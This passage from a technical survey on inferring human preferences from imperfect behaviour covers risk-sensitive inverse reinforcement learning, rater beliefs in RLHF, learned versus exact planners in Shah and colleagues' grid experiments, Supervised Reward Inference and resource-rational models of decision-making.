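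*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier work on modelling people's suboptimality, including work by Evans and colleagues, assumes that a person's policy stays fixed over time. Reddy and colleagues assume that T̂ is fixed. They consider this reasonable for someone who has practised with a system but still finds it unintuitive, though it would be a poor assumption for a beginner.

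### Attitudes to risk

Most methods assume that people care only about the average outcome. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, drop this assumption. They work with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, and suppose that a person judges an uncertain cost Z by its worst average over a set 𝒫 of probability distributions:

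ρ(Z) = max E_p[Z], taken over all p in 𝒫

If 𝒫 contains only the true probabilities, the person is risk-neutral. If it contains every possible distribution, they prepare for the worst thing that could happen. Most people are somewhere in between. One risk measure in this family averages over the worst cases, such as the worst 5% (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017, in an extended version of the work, *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*).

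A set of distributions can also represent dislike of unknown odds. Imagine one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. People prefer to draw from the first urn whether red or black pays $10. No single estimate of the mixture explains both choices, but a set of estimates can. Suppose someone considers every mixture possible and judges each draw by its expected payoff under the worst one. Whichever colour pays, they value a draw from the first urn at $5 and a draw from the second at $0.

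An observer could mistake a driver's caution for a preference. Suppose the car ahead has a 2.5% chance of braking. Following it closely costs 100 if it brakes and nothing otherwise, while hanging back always costs 5. A risk-neutral driver follows closely, at an average cost of 2.5. A driver whose set 𝒫 includes a 20% chance of braking evaluates following closely at a cost of 20, and so hangs back. An observer who assumes risk neutrality can explain this only by changing the costs, for instance by concluding that following closely costs the driver more than 200 if the car brakes.

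Majumdar and colleagues asked ten people to follow an erratic car in a driving game. The car chose a new manoeuvre every two seconds. Just after each choice, there was no uncertainty about what the car was doing, so the researchers used the drivers' reactions then to estimate the costs. They used the drivers' behaviour just before the next manoeuvre to estimate 𝒫. The algorithm starts with every possible distribution and uses each observation to remove some. One minute of driving per person was enough to distinguish a driver who regularly dropped back before each manoeuvre from one who stayed close throughout.

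In a second minute of driving, the risk-sensitive model predicted the distance to the car ahead better than a risk-neutral model for 8 of the 10 people, with errors up to about 30% smaller. For Participant 9, its error was about twice as large as the risk-neutral model's, 11.6 against 5.6. The estimated 𝒫 for this person covered nearly every possible distribution, which Majumdar and colleagues take as a sign that more training data was needed. Across all ten people, the two models had almost the same average error, 5.9 and 6.0. The extended version uses a more realistic simulator and a model with a longer planning horizon. Its predictions were again better than the risk-neutral model's, especially where a collision was possible.

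The study tests predictions of behaviour, not the inferred reward. The drivers' caution also may not be a bias, since they didn't know the car's probabilities and a person might endorse their own caution on reflection. If they would endorse it, an assistant should respect 𝒫 instead of correcting for it, but the fitted model is the same whether or not the caution is a bias.

### Raters and language models

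Recent work models named errors in the people who rate AI systems and in the systems themselves. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) consider raters who compare two clips of an agent's behaviour. In their example, the first clip shows a car taking a quick road along a cliff edge, and the second shows a car taking a slow road inland. A rater who trusts the car to drive well may prefer the first clip, while one who expects it to swerve may prefer the second, even if both raters want the same things. The standard model would attribute their different choices to a difference in what they want.

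Dandekar and colleagues score each action by how good it would be if the agent afterwards behaved as the rater expects, and put these scores into the Boltzmann formula. They prove that, with noiseless choices and a simple enough agent, an error of δ in the value of one action lowers the trained agent's expected reward by at most δ / (1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an error of 1 lowers it by at most 10.

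In a simulated grid with cliffs, raters with roughly accurate beliefs about how often the agent acted at random usually produced the best results. When the agent acted at random half the time, raters who knew this produced an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for raters who assumed it never did. But when the agent acted at random 10% of the time, raters who assumed it never acted at random did better than those who knew the true rate, with average returns of 3.11 and 1.47 respectively.

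Dandekar and colleagues also showed people a video of a simulated car driving either safely or badly, then asked them to compare other clips. After exclusions, there were 46 people in each group. Those who saw bad driving chose the cautious clips more often than those who saw safe driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small and neither group differed significantly from a third group that saw no video. They recommend showing raters what the agent can actually do, which removes some of the error before anyone has to model it. They don't try to infer each rater's beliefs.

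*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* uses named biases more crudely, by lowering β for suspect choices. A language model judges how suspect each choice is from both the question and the answer chosen, so a rater who avoids a well-known bias keeps their full influence. Unlike a planner with the bias written in, this method doesn't use the direction of the error to infer what the rater wanted.

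The demonstrator can also be a language model. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, studied three of them playing games about public goods, shared risks and common resources. The reward function has weights for the player's own earnings, the partner's earnings, inequality and the environment. Five further numbers describe imperfect choice, and the observer infers everything jointly, as Evans and colleagues did. The choice rule is

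P(a | s) = (1 − ε) [(1 − ω) P_full(a | s) + ω P_one(a | s)] + ε / n

Here ε is the probability of a random lapse, n is the number of available actions, and ω is the probability of looking only one step ahead. P_full and P_one are the Boltzmann choice probabilities under full and one-step planning. They contain the other three numbers: a discount factor, a tendency to repeat the previous action, and β.

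This model predicted unseen choices better than one that inferred preferences while assuming nearly perfect planning. Abels and colleagues had instructed the language models to hold particular preferences, so they could compare the inferred weights with known ones, which studies of people cannot do. The correlation between the two ranged from 0.87 to 0.92 across the three games. However, for players told to care only about the environment, the inferred environmental weight averaged 0.985 in the shared-risk game and 0.423 in the common-resource game. The players may have followed the instruction less closely in the common-resource game, or the method may have inferred their preferences incorrectly. Restraint in that game can also raise a player's own earnings, which makes concern for the environment harder to distinguish from self-interest.

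A low contribution to a public good could come from indifference to the partner, short-sighted planning or discounting. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that joint estimation doesn't uniquely separate preferences from decision-making. Their prior favours nearly optimal behaviour, so when a mistake and a preference explain the data equally well, the method tends to attribute the behaviour to the preference.

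### Errors that are not on the list

Hand-specified models need little data because the researcher has already specified the form of the bias. Once k is known, a single walk limits the café's value to between 2 and 3 donuts. The fitted quantities are also much easier to check than the weights of a neural network, because they have meanings people understand. An economist can say whether k = 1 is plausible, and a pilot can say whether a game feels too fast.

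A model with named biases can only treat an error missing from its list as noise or as a preference. Suppose the person who walked to the second donut shop wanted a donut and didn't know about the nearer shop. A model that includes hyperbolic discounting but not false beliefs will infer that they prefer the café, and an assistant using it will steer them away from the donuts they wanted. The standard Boltzmann model, which includes no biases, gets the preference right here. Researchers have also measured how much less accurate the inferences become when they deliberately give the observer the wrong bias.

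*Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) describes a similar failure for people whose choices come from a fast, automatic system interacting with a slow, deliberate one. An observer who assumes a single rational planner can infer the wrong goals and recommend interventions that leave the person worse off. An algorithm adapted to the two systems infers the goals correctly, but only because the researcher knew to model both systems.

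Adding more biases to the model helps only up to a point. With a grid of ten values for each quantity, every added bias multiplies the number of combinations by ten. It also gives the observer another way to explain the same behaviour, so the conclusions become less definite. There is also no standard form for specifying a bias. Armstrong argues in *What are biases, anyway?* that the word covers mathematical objects of very different types.

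Sometimes the observer can't detect a bias even when it is on the list. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a person who repeatedly chooses between options that either succeed or fail, while an observer sees the choices but not the results. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and the person mistakes 40% of its failures for successes. They perceive a success rate of 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 70%, so they behave exactly like an unbiased person whose option really succeeds 70% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that the observer can't tell these two people apart, no matter how many choices the observer sees.

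They also prove that an observer who can interfere may do better when the bias depends on what the person already believes, as confirmation bias does. The observer makes a favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person eventually gives up on it, while someone who starts out confident enough and explains away each failure is likely to keep choosing it.

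## Learning the planner from data

A planner learned from data needs no list of biases, so in principle it can capture errors that nobody has named. Shah and colleagues tested how well this works, using a neural network as the planner.

### A network built to plan

The network has to turn any reward function into behaviour, including ones not seen in training, so Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, whose structure copies a standard planning algorithm called value iteration. The algorithm starts with a rough value for each square of a map and improves it in rounds. In each round it scores every action in every square by adding the immediate reward to the average value of the squares the action might lead to. The best score becomes the square's new value. A reward raises the value of the squares next to it after one round, and of those two steps away after two.

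On a grid, an action leads only to nearby squares, so the same small calculation works everywhere. A value iteration network performs this calculation with a convolution, which applies a single set of weights to each square and its neighbours, and then takes the maximum over the actions. The network is a good planner if the weights it learns in training match the true chances of moving in each direction, but an overconfident one if they exaggerate the chance of a move succeeding.

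The network ran for 10 rounds, which is short for a walled 14 × 14 grid where the best square can be more than 10 steps away. In a podcast interview with Filan (2020), Rohin Shah said he thought the horizon was too short for the network to represent optimal planning exactly. When the network was learning badly, he worked out by hand which weights optimal planning would need and found that the original design could not accommodate them. He added a layer to the part that processes rewards, and the trained network then did much better.

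This design limits which human errors the network can learn. The same weights apply to every grid, so the network can represent a person who always overestimates the chance of success, but it can't easily represent someone who is wrong about one neighbourhood, such as a person who doesn't know about the nearer donut shop.

### Training with and without known rewards

Write f for the network and θ for its weights. Given a world and a reward function, f returns a probability for each action in each square. The mismatch between these probabilities and the demonstrator's policy is a cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives low probability to what the demonstrator does. Every step of the network is differentiable, so a computer can calculate how a small change in any weight, or in the reward of any square, would change the mismatch. This allows two operations:

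Train the planner: hold the rewards fixed and adjust θ to reduce the mismatch.

Infer the rewards: hold θ fixed and adjust the rewards to reduce the mismatch.

Algorithm 1 first trains the planner, a neural network, on 7,000 tasks with known rewards. It then freezes the network's weights and, for 1,000 new tasks, adjusts the reward of each square until the network reproduces what the demonstrator does.

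Algorithm 2 has no known rewards and must adjust the planner and the rewards together. From a random start it would run straight into Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result, so it starts from a planner that is close to optimal:

1. Generate 7,000 random worlds and rewards, and calculate the optimal policy for each.
2. Train the network to reproduce these optimal policies.
3. Hold the network fixed and make a first estimate of the demonstrator's rewards.
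4. Adjust the network and the rewards together until they fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

The method builds in the assumption that the demonstrator is nearly optimal only by starting training from an optimal planner. Filan objected in the interview that the strength of this assumption depends on incidental choices, such as how long the training runs and how large its steps are. He suggested that a penalty for moving the weights away from those of an optimal planner would be easier to control. Shah agreed that this seemed better, and said that starting from an optimal planner was just the first approach he had thought of.

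Both algorithms also assume that the demonstrator uses the same planner in similar tasks. Shah told Filan that he couldn't state this assumption formally. The code implements it by using one network for all the tasks, with a small penalty on large weights.

### Twelve simulated demonstrators

Shah and colleagues generated random grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares and walls on at most half of the remaining squares. The demonstrator could move in four directions or stay put, and its moves sometimes slipped sideways. There were six kinds of demonstrator: an optimal one, a naive hyperbolic discounter, a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, a myopic one that planned only a short way ahead, one that overestimated the chance of its moves succeeding, and one that underestimated it. Each had a noiseless version, which chose among the actions it scored highest, and a noisy version, which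 applied the Boltzmann rule to the same scores. The algorithms received 8,000 policies from each demonstrator, each covering every square of its grid.

For comparison, the researchers trained the same network to imitate simulated optimal agents or simulated Boltzmann agents, the two usual assumptions, and used it to infer rewards from all twelve demonstrators. Because these baselines share the same imperfect network, the comparison isolates the effect of the assumption. The researchers also tried an exact planner that needs no training. It uses soft value iteration, which replaces the maximum with a smooth version so that a computer can still work backwards from behaviour to rewards. The table gives the percentage of attainable reward obtained.

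| Demonstrator | Network assuming optimality | Network assuming Boltzmann | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 | Exact planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 | 98.1 |
| Naive | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.1 | 87.5 | 96.1 |
| Sophisticated | 87.5 | 77.1 | 91.8 | 87.9 | 96.7 |
| Myopic | 82.8 | 77.0 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 87.5 |
| Overconfident | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 | 97.5 |
| Underconfident | 88.0 | 74.7 | 86.7 | 88.5 | 98.9 |
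| Noisy, otherwise optimal | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy naive | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 | 47.7 |
| Noisy sophisticated | 51.5 | 74.5 | 98.8 | 77.0 | 48.0 |
| Noisy myopic | 77.7 | 90.8 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 83.4 |
| Noisy overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 8.7 |
| Noisy underconfident | 86.7 | 91.3 | 91.2 | 92.4 | 92.1 |
| Average | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |

On average, both learning algorithms beat both fixed assumptions. Algorithm 2 depends completely on its starting point. When the researchers skipped the simulated optimal agents and trained the planner and rewards together from scratch, the share fell to 2.6% for each of the twelve demonstrators, about what a random reward function would give. The inferred rewards apparently did not depend on which demonstrator's behaviour the network was fitting.

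Algorithm 1, which is given 7,000 reward functions, leads Algorithm 2 by 3 points on average, but the whole lead comes from the noisy naive and noisy sophisticated discounters. Over the other ten demonstrators, Algorithm 2 is slightly ahead, with 88.4% against 87.7%. Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help quite a bit more. According to the paper, Algorithm 2 benefits from starting near an optimal planner, which is a good guess for most of these demonstrators.

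The table also suggests that much of what the networks learned was how noisy the demonstrator was. Without its last step, Algorithm 2 is the same as the network that assumes optimality. The last step raises the average for noiseless demonstrators only from 86.6% to 87.0%, even though five of the six are biased. For noisy demonstrators, it raises the average from 47.4% to 85.8%. Choosing between the two fixed assumptions based only on whether the demonstrator was noisy would average 85.7%. Algorithm 2 barely improves on that, and Algorithm 1 improves on it by about 4 points, nearly all from the two noisy discounters.

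One reason is that the score depends mostly on finding the best square. A biased demonstrator that eventually reaches that square reveals where it is, and the perfect planner used for scoring then takes a better route. Among the noiseless demonstrators, the exact planner did worst on the myopic one. This fits the explanation, because an agent that sees only nearby rewards rarely has to choose between two distant ones, so its behaviour rarely shows which is larger.

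### Does the approximation cost more than the learning gains?

Shah and colleagues concluded that the benefit of learning the planner is "dwarfed" by the loss from replacing an exact planner with a neural network. As evidence, they report results for the optimal demonstrator of 98.1% with the exact planner, 86.9% with Algorithm 1 and 86.2% with Algorithm 2. But the 86.2% comes from a variant that alternates between adjusting the planner and adjusting the rewards. Algorithm 2 as they define it adjusts both at once and scored 88.5%, which is still about 10 points below the exact planner.

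The conclusion holds only for noiseless demonstrators. On all six of these, the exact planner beats Algorithm 1, by 9 points on average, and Algorithm 1 does no better on average than the network that assumes optimality. On the six noisy demonstrators, the exact planner does worse than Algorithm 1 on five, often by a large margin, and averages 48% against 92%. Over all twelve, the exact planner scores 71.9%, 18 points behind Algorithm 1 and 8 points behind the network that assumes Boltzmann behaviour.

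The approximation loss is also limited, because no planner can collect more than 100% of the attainable reward. Algorithm 1 already averages 89.5%, so a perfect planner for each demonstrator could add at most 10.5 points. Learning gained 22.5 points over assuming optimality and 9.8 over assuming Boltzmann behaviour, so on average the loss can't be much larger than either gain. The only gain it could greatly exceed is the 4 points over an observer who already knows whether the demonstrator is noisy. For the two noisy discounters, the loss was less than 2 points, because Algorithm 1 collected more than 98% of the attainable reward.

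The exact planner probably failed because it expected too little noise, so its failures don't show that exact planning is a bad idea. Its scores on noisy demonstrators are close to those of the network that assumes optimality, for example 8.7% and 8.5% on the noisy but otherwise optimal one. An exact planner with the right amount of noise would be a fairer comparison, but the table doesn't include one. Shah told Filan that someone willing to assume Boltzmann behaviour could plan exactly and would do better than the network version. Such a planner might well beat Algorithm 1 on most of the noisy demonstrators, but it would have to know the noise level.

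### Good predictions from meaningless rewards

Shah and colleagues also measured how often each method predicted the demonstrator's next action once the walls had moved. With five actions to choose from, a guess is right 20% of the time. These are the results for the optimal demonstrator:

| Method | Actions predicted correctly | Share of attainable reward |
|---|---|---|
| Joint training from scratch | 72.4% | 2.6% |
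| Algorithm 2 | 63.6% | 88.5% |
| Algorithm 1 | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |

For all twelve demonstrators, joint training from scratch had the highest prediction accuracy, between 62% and 73%, and the exact planner had the lowest, between 20% and 26%. However, the exact planner was the best at finding the reward, and joint training from scratch was the worst.

Joint training from scratch can predict behaviour well because nothing forces the network to use its "reward" numbers as rewards. They can be any code from which the network can reconstruct the behaviour, so a perfect planner that does use them as rewards goes to an arbitrary square. The exact planner has the opposite problem, which the paper doesn't fully explain. Ties between equally good actions lower every method's accuracy, but they don't explain why the exact planner's accuracy is so close to guessing.

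### Mapping behaviour straight to reward

Algorithm 1 learns how rewards lead to behaviour and then has to run the network backwards. With the same kind of data, a researcher could train a network in the backward direction from the start. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, do this. Their training data consist of many tasks, each with some recorded behaviour and a sample of states labelled with their true rewards. One network, f, condenses the behaviour into a short summary of the task. A second network, g, takes a state s and the summary, and predicts the reward r(s). Training adjusts both to minimise

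average of [ g(s, f(behaviour)) − r(s) ]²

This formula only requires the behaviour to be correlated with the reward, so even a gesture can be used. It contains no planner and doesn't assume that the person is trying to do well. The labelled states needn't come from the behaviour, and Schwarzer and colleagues recommend taking them from everywhere a machine might later go while pursuing the inferred reward.

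Squared error is smallest when the prediction is an average, so with enough data the network predicts the average reward among all the training cases with the same behaviour. For example, if 70% of the people in the training data who walked past one donut shop and into another valued the café at 10 and a donut at 6, and the other 30% valued the café at 4 and a donut at 8, the network should predict 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 for the café and 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 8 = 6.6 for a donut. Leaving aside the cost of walking, an assistant would direct the next such person to the café. If the assistant knows only the walk, this is its best choice, because the café has the higher average reward among people who walked this way.

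Schwarzer and colleagues prove a general version of this. As the number of training tasks grows, the predicted rewards approach the average reward given the behaviour, and the expected reward of the best plans for those predictions approaches the highest achievable from that behaviour. They also prove that if the prediction is within δ of the correct average in every state, acting on it reduces expected reward by at most 2δ / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 reduces expected reward by at most 0.2.

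The theorem has several premises. Some are technical, such as bounded rewards and functions that don't change too abruptly. Three matter more in practice:

- The network must be able to represent the correct average, and training must find the best fit to the data.
- The labelled states must cover everywhere that the machine could go.
- The behaviour and rewards in training must come from the same distribution as those in use.

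The guarantee is also limited by what behaviour reveals. If two groups want opposite things but behave identically, the network averages them, and no amount of data can distinguish them.

### How much of the 2019 verdict survives

Schwarzer and colleagues reran the grid-world benchmark with their method added. They used 5,000 tasks with known rewards for training, 2,000 for checking progress and 1,000 for testing, so their method had the same 7,000 known reward functions as Algorithm 1. It took as input the demonstrator's full policy, with the action probabilities and walls for each square, and output a reward for every square at once. In the 2026 version of the paper, they describe the result as near the ceiling.

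So neural networks can infer rewards on this benchmark without the loss that Shah and colleagues found, which came from inferring rewards through a learned planner. Running a planner backwards probably makes its flaws worse, because the search can return any rewards that make the network's output match the observed behaviour, including patterns that no real task would have. Shah and colleagues did not restrict the rewards. A network trained on thousands of true reward functions also learns what they tend to look like, and in these grids they all have seven non-zero squares.

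The result doesn't apply to the other half of the 2019 findings, because Supervised Reward Inference requires labelled examples and Algorithm 2 infers rewards without any. A researcher who has no known rewards still has to choose between a learned planner that starts near optimality and an exact one with built-in assumptions. Shah and colleagues expected that agents would need a middle ground between learning from data and using known human biases, and they may still be right for that researcher.

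The new method also works outside grids. Schwarzer and colleagues tested it on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. In the reaching task the hand must reach a goal position, and in the harder pick-and-place task it must carry an object there. The score at each moment is 1 when the hand or object is at the goal and 0 when it is as far away as it was at the start. These scores are averaged over the whole attempt. They normally trained the method on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each.

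The demonstrations were deliberately bad. In one condition the hand only gestured towards the goal and never touched the object. In another, it drew a circle around the mirror image of the goal. The researchers compared the method with three standard ways of imitating demonstrations and with a robot trained on the true reward:

| Task and demonstrations | Supervised Reward Inference | Imitation methods | Training on the true reward |
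|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, from gestures | 0.82 | about 0 | 0.90 |
| Reaching, from mirrored circles | 0.93 | −0.93 to −1.81 | 0.96 |
| Pick and place, from mirrored circles | 0.78 | about 0 | 0.90 |

The imitation methods could not have succeeded here, because they assume that the demonstrator is doing the task and they had no access to the labelled tasks. Their scores show that copying can't solve the problem, but not how well a competing method with the same labels would perform.

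Scores depend heavily on the amount of data. With 100 labelled states in each of 80 reaching tasks (8,000 labels in total), the score from mirrored circles was 0.50. Schwarzer and colleagues call the rewards learned from this little data reasonable, though the hand got only about halfway to the goal on average. With 1,000 labels per task, the score rose to 0.79. For pick and place, the score rose from 0.02 with 8,000 labels to 0.77 with 320,000.

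Small errors in the predicted reward can cause serious problems, because the robot searches for whatever scores highest. The network sometimes predicted high rewards in places that the labelled states had left out, and the robot pursued those rewards when it explored there. In the pick-and-place task, the network tended to use its limited capacity to predict the large bonus for success, and it predicted the small rewards for approaching and grasping the object less accurately. Robots trained on those predictions often never picked anything up. Schwarzer and colleagues reduced this problem by gradually increasing the share of training states in which the arm was handling the object.

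Predicting the position of the goal instead of the reward worked better with little data. With 80 tasks, it scored 0.76 in pick and place, while the best reward-based result was 0.50. But the researcher has to know already that what the person wants can be described as one position in space, as it can when a robot arm is moving a block, so the method wouldn't work for someone deciding whether to quit smoking.

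### Where would the true rewards come from?

Every demonstrator in these experiments is simulated, so the true rewards are already available. Shah told Filan that having known rewards is "unrealistic in practice" and that he included the case mainly to build intuition.

Experimenters can create known rewards by paying people, but a second $100 may be worth less to someone than the first. Filan mentioned that experimental economists get around this by paying in lottery tickets. If a person cares about expected utility, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one, because they double the chance of the prize. The experimenter then knows the true reward without assuming that the person pursues it well. This works for laboratory tasks, but the observer then has to assume that the person makes the same mistakes outside the laboratory.

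For behaviour outside the laboratory, Schwarzer and colleagues suggest having people label goals, rewards or preferences, or estimating rewards from speech and facial expressions. The method would then learn to predict these labels, whether or not they are correct. If the labellers assume that daily smokers like smoking, the network will learn to infer the same, and more data will make it more confident. If they take a smoker's wish to quit at face value, the network will infer that wish instead. Training the network does not help determine which labellers are right, so the labels supply the normative assumptions that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs.

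Instead of known rewards, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) assumes that the researcher can state a limit on how far each person falls short of the best possible result. It also assumes that everyone shares one reward function, and it keeps every reward function under which each person's behaviour stays within their limit. Suppose one commuter takes the tunnel and falls at most 2 units short of the best result, while another takes the bridge and falls at most 1 unit short. Then the tunnel is at most 2 units worse than the bridge and at most 1 unit better.

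The researcher needs no labels and no theory of why people err, but does need a source for the limits. A limit that is too tight can exclude the true reward function, and one that is too loose excludes very little. No limit of this kind can rule out the explanation that every reward is zero and the person is indifferent.

### When the behaviour changes between training and use

A network trained on mirrored circles learns that people want the point opposite the one they circle. If an ordinary person then circled the thing they wanted, the robot would head for the other side of the table. The labelled data would not reveal the problem, because the network's answers are correct within the training distribution. Schwarzer and colleagues state in their abstract that the behaviour has to come from the same distribution in training and in deployment.

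A change in what people want can harm the network's predictions as much as a change in how they plan. In the café example, suppose the network is used in a city where only 30% of the people who take that walk prefer the café. The correct averages there are 5.8 for the café and 7.4 for a donut, but the network still predicts 8.2 and 6.6. A learned planner is less affected by this change because it describes how a given reward leads to behaviour, and it stays valid if people plan the same way but want different things. Algorithm 1 gains this robustness but incurs the approximation loss.

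People also change as they gain experience. Someone new to a streaming service may sample several genres before discovering that they like thrillers most. An observer trained on experienced viewers would take the early choices as evidence of broad tastes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* studies what an observer can infer about such a person without examples of how they learn. The observer sees the choices but not how much the person enjoyed each one, and has to estimate the reward function as the choices come in.

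The weaker of its two assumptions is that the learner has no regret in the long run, meaning that the total reward it loses, compared with always taking the best action, grows more slowly than the number of choices. The average loss per choice therefore shrinks towards zero. An observer can then look for the best action simply by guessing that it is whatever the learner did last. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and there is only one situation, an observer who follows these guesses loses at most 1 more in total than the learner. With many situations, the extra loss is at most the number of situations.

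In general, an observer can recover nothing beyond the best action. A viewer who watches only thrillers from the first day has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and every other genre 0, and also none if every genre is equally good. The choices are identical in both cases, so any estimate the observer makes of the genres' values will stay wrong by a fixed amount in at least one of them, however long the viewing goes on.

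Knowing only a person's favourite option would be enough to score well on the benchmark of Shah and colleagues, where only finding the best plan counts. An assistant in a changing world needs to know more, because if the person's favourite café closes, it has to work out where to take them instead.

The observer can learn more from a person who chooses by the Boltzmann rule and whose estimates of the rewards get closer to the truth over time. Such a person never entirely stops choosing the worse options, so the observer can recover the rewards up to a constant by counting how often each action occurs, taking logarithms and dividing by β.

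Early choices distort the counts, but the distortion fades. Suppose β is 1, thrillers are worth one unit more than comedies, and a viewer picks between them at random for the first 100 films before learning the difference. The gap estimated from the counts is about 0.89 after 1,000 films and about 0.99 after 10,000. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves that the average error shrinks in this way if the learner's own estimates improve quickly enough. The observer has to know β and wait until the learner has tried every action at least once. The bound on the error loosens as the least common action gets rarer.

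These results reduce the need for matching behaviour, since an observer can cope with some change in the demonstrator without having seen examples of it. But both kinds of learner largely correct their mistakes over time. A no-regret learner eventually loses almost nothing per choice, and a Boltzmann learner eventually has accurate estimates and makes only random slips, which the paper acknowledges doesn't capture the bounded rationality of real people. Neither model describes someone who has joined a gym every January for ten years and stopped going every February, despite having had plenty of time to learn.

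## Deriving errors from a limited search

People keep making some mistakes even with experience, because avoiding them would take more thought than it is worth. Finding the best of forty restaurants, for example, means comparing forty menus, so most hungry people settle for one that looks good enough. Derived models start from this trade-off between the quality of a choice and the thought it requires.

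Lieder and Griffiths (2020) state the general principle in *Resource-rational analysis*. Of all the ways of deciding that a human brain can carry out, a resource-rational person uses the one, h, that maximises

E[value of the result of h] − E[cost of running h]

Searching takes time and mental effort that the person could have spent on something else. Suppose that comparing every restaurant leads to a meal worth 10 and takes effort worth 4, while picking the first decent one leads to a meal worth 8 and takes effort worth 1. After subtracting the effort, picking the first decent one is better, by 7 to 6. If the person is instead choosing a wedding venue, and the results are worth ten times as much for the same effort, comparing everything is better, by 96 to 79. The same person therefore chooses a restaurant carelessly and a wedding venue carefully, and the researcher doesn't have to specify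 a separate bias for restaurants.

A limited search affects what an observer can learn from a choice. Lieder and Griffiths give the example of someone who wants to win at least $5 and can choose among seven gambles. The second one pays between $5.50 and $9.75, so the person takes it without looking at the rest. An observer who assumes that the person compared all seven will conclude that the person prefers the second gamble to the last five, which the person never saw.

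Working out the best way to decide could take more effort than the decision itself. Lieder and Griffiths suggest that people rarely have to do this, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already given them good rules of thumb. They describe their approach as a method for building models, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people really are. The researcher proposes which operations the mind can perform and how much time and effort they take, derives the best strategy, and compares it with behaviour. If the predictions fail, the researcher revises the assumed time and effort, which leaves some freedom to choose values that fit.

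### The Boltzmann model as a derived model

With one particular cost of thinking, this principle leads to the standard noise model. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, suppose that a person starts with default probabilities P₀(a) for the available actions and has to do some work to move away from them. The person picks the final probabilities P(a) that maximise

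Σ P(a) Q(a) − (1/β) Σ P(a) log [P(a) / P₀(a)]

The first sum is the expected value of the choice. The second measures the information needed to move from the default probabilities to the final ones, and 1/β is the amount subtracted from the expected value for each unit of that information.

To find the maximum, take the derivative with respect to each P(a). Since the probabilities have to add up to 1, the derivatives must all equal the same constant:

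Q(a) − (1/β) (log [P(a) / P₀(a)] + 1) = constant

Rearranging gives

P(a) = P₀(a) exp(β Q(a)) / Σ P₀(a′) exp(β Q(a′))

If every action is equally likely by default, P₀ cancels, leaving the Boltzmann model. If two actions are worth 2 and 1 and β = 1, the person takes the better one 73% of the time. The expected value is 1.73, and subtracting an information penalty of 0.11 leaves 1.62. Always taking the better action is worth 2, but the penalty is 0.69, which leaves 1.31. Choosing at random is worth 1.5 and has no penalty.

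The logarithm comes from three assumptions about the effort of narrowing down a set of possibilities: it depends only on probabilities, it adds up over successive steps, and it is greater for less probable outcomes. Narrowing eight equally likely options down to one therefore takes three times as much effort as narrowing two down to one. Ortega and Braun compare this to the work needed to squeeze a gas molecule into a smaller part of a box.

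In this derivation, β is the amount of information a person can process for each unit of value, but the predictions don't change if the defaults are equal. An observer then infers the same rewards whether the randomness comes from carelessness or from sensibly saving effort.

Unequal defaults change the predictions and can represent habits. Suppose a smoker's default is to smoke on 99% of days, abstaining is worth one unit more than smoking, and β is 1. The odds of smoking are 99/e, so the person smokes on about 97% of days despite preferring not to. But someone with no habit who values smoking 3.6 units more than abstaining would smoke just as often. The formula multiplies the default by exp(βQ), so a stronger habit has the same effect as a higher value, and an observer can't distinguish them from this choice alone.

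### When the best action is hard to find

The Boltzmann formula uses the true value of each action, as if the person already knew it, but finding that value is often the difficult part. For example, two chess positions might each offer two moves, one that wins and one that loses. In the first position the winning move is checkmate, and in the second it wins only after ten more accurate moves. If a win is worth 1, a loss −1, and delay doesn't matter, the two moves differ in value by 2 in both positions. At β = 1, the model therefore gives the winning move a probability of 88% in both, though a beginner would find the checkmate and probably miss the longer win.

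*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) gives a similar example in a maze. An agent that can easily find paths to both an orange star and a blue star goes to the orange one. When the path to the orange star is harder to find but the same length, the agent goes to the blue star instead. A single value of β can't explain the switch, because the lengths of the best paths haven't changed. An observer who ignores the difficulty of the search may conclude that the agent's preferences have changed.

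Their solution is to make the search itself part of the human model. At each step the person draws a search budget b, such as a number of moves to look ahead, and then picks an action using a search that stops when the budget runs out. The observer doesn't see the budget and so adds up the possibilities:

P(a | s) = Σ P(b | person) P(a | s, reward, b)

The sum runs over all budgets b. The observer then adjusts the reward function and each person's distribution of budgets together to maximize the probability of the recorded actions. People with different budgets can share a reward function, as when chess players all want to win.

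Running a separate search for every possible budget would be slow. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using anytime algorithms, which improve their answer step by step and can return one whenever they stop. A search that looks 20 moves ahead produces the answers for 1 to 19 moves along the way, so the observer gets all 20 with about as much computation as the last one requires.

### A one-step search for lunch

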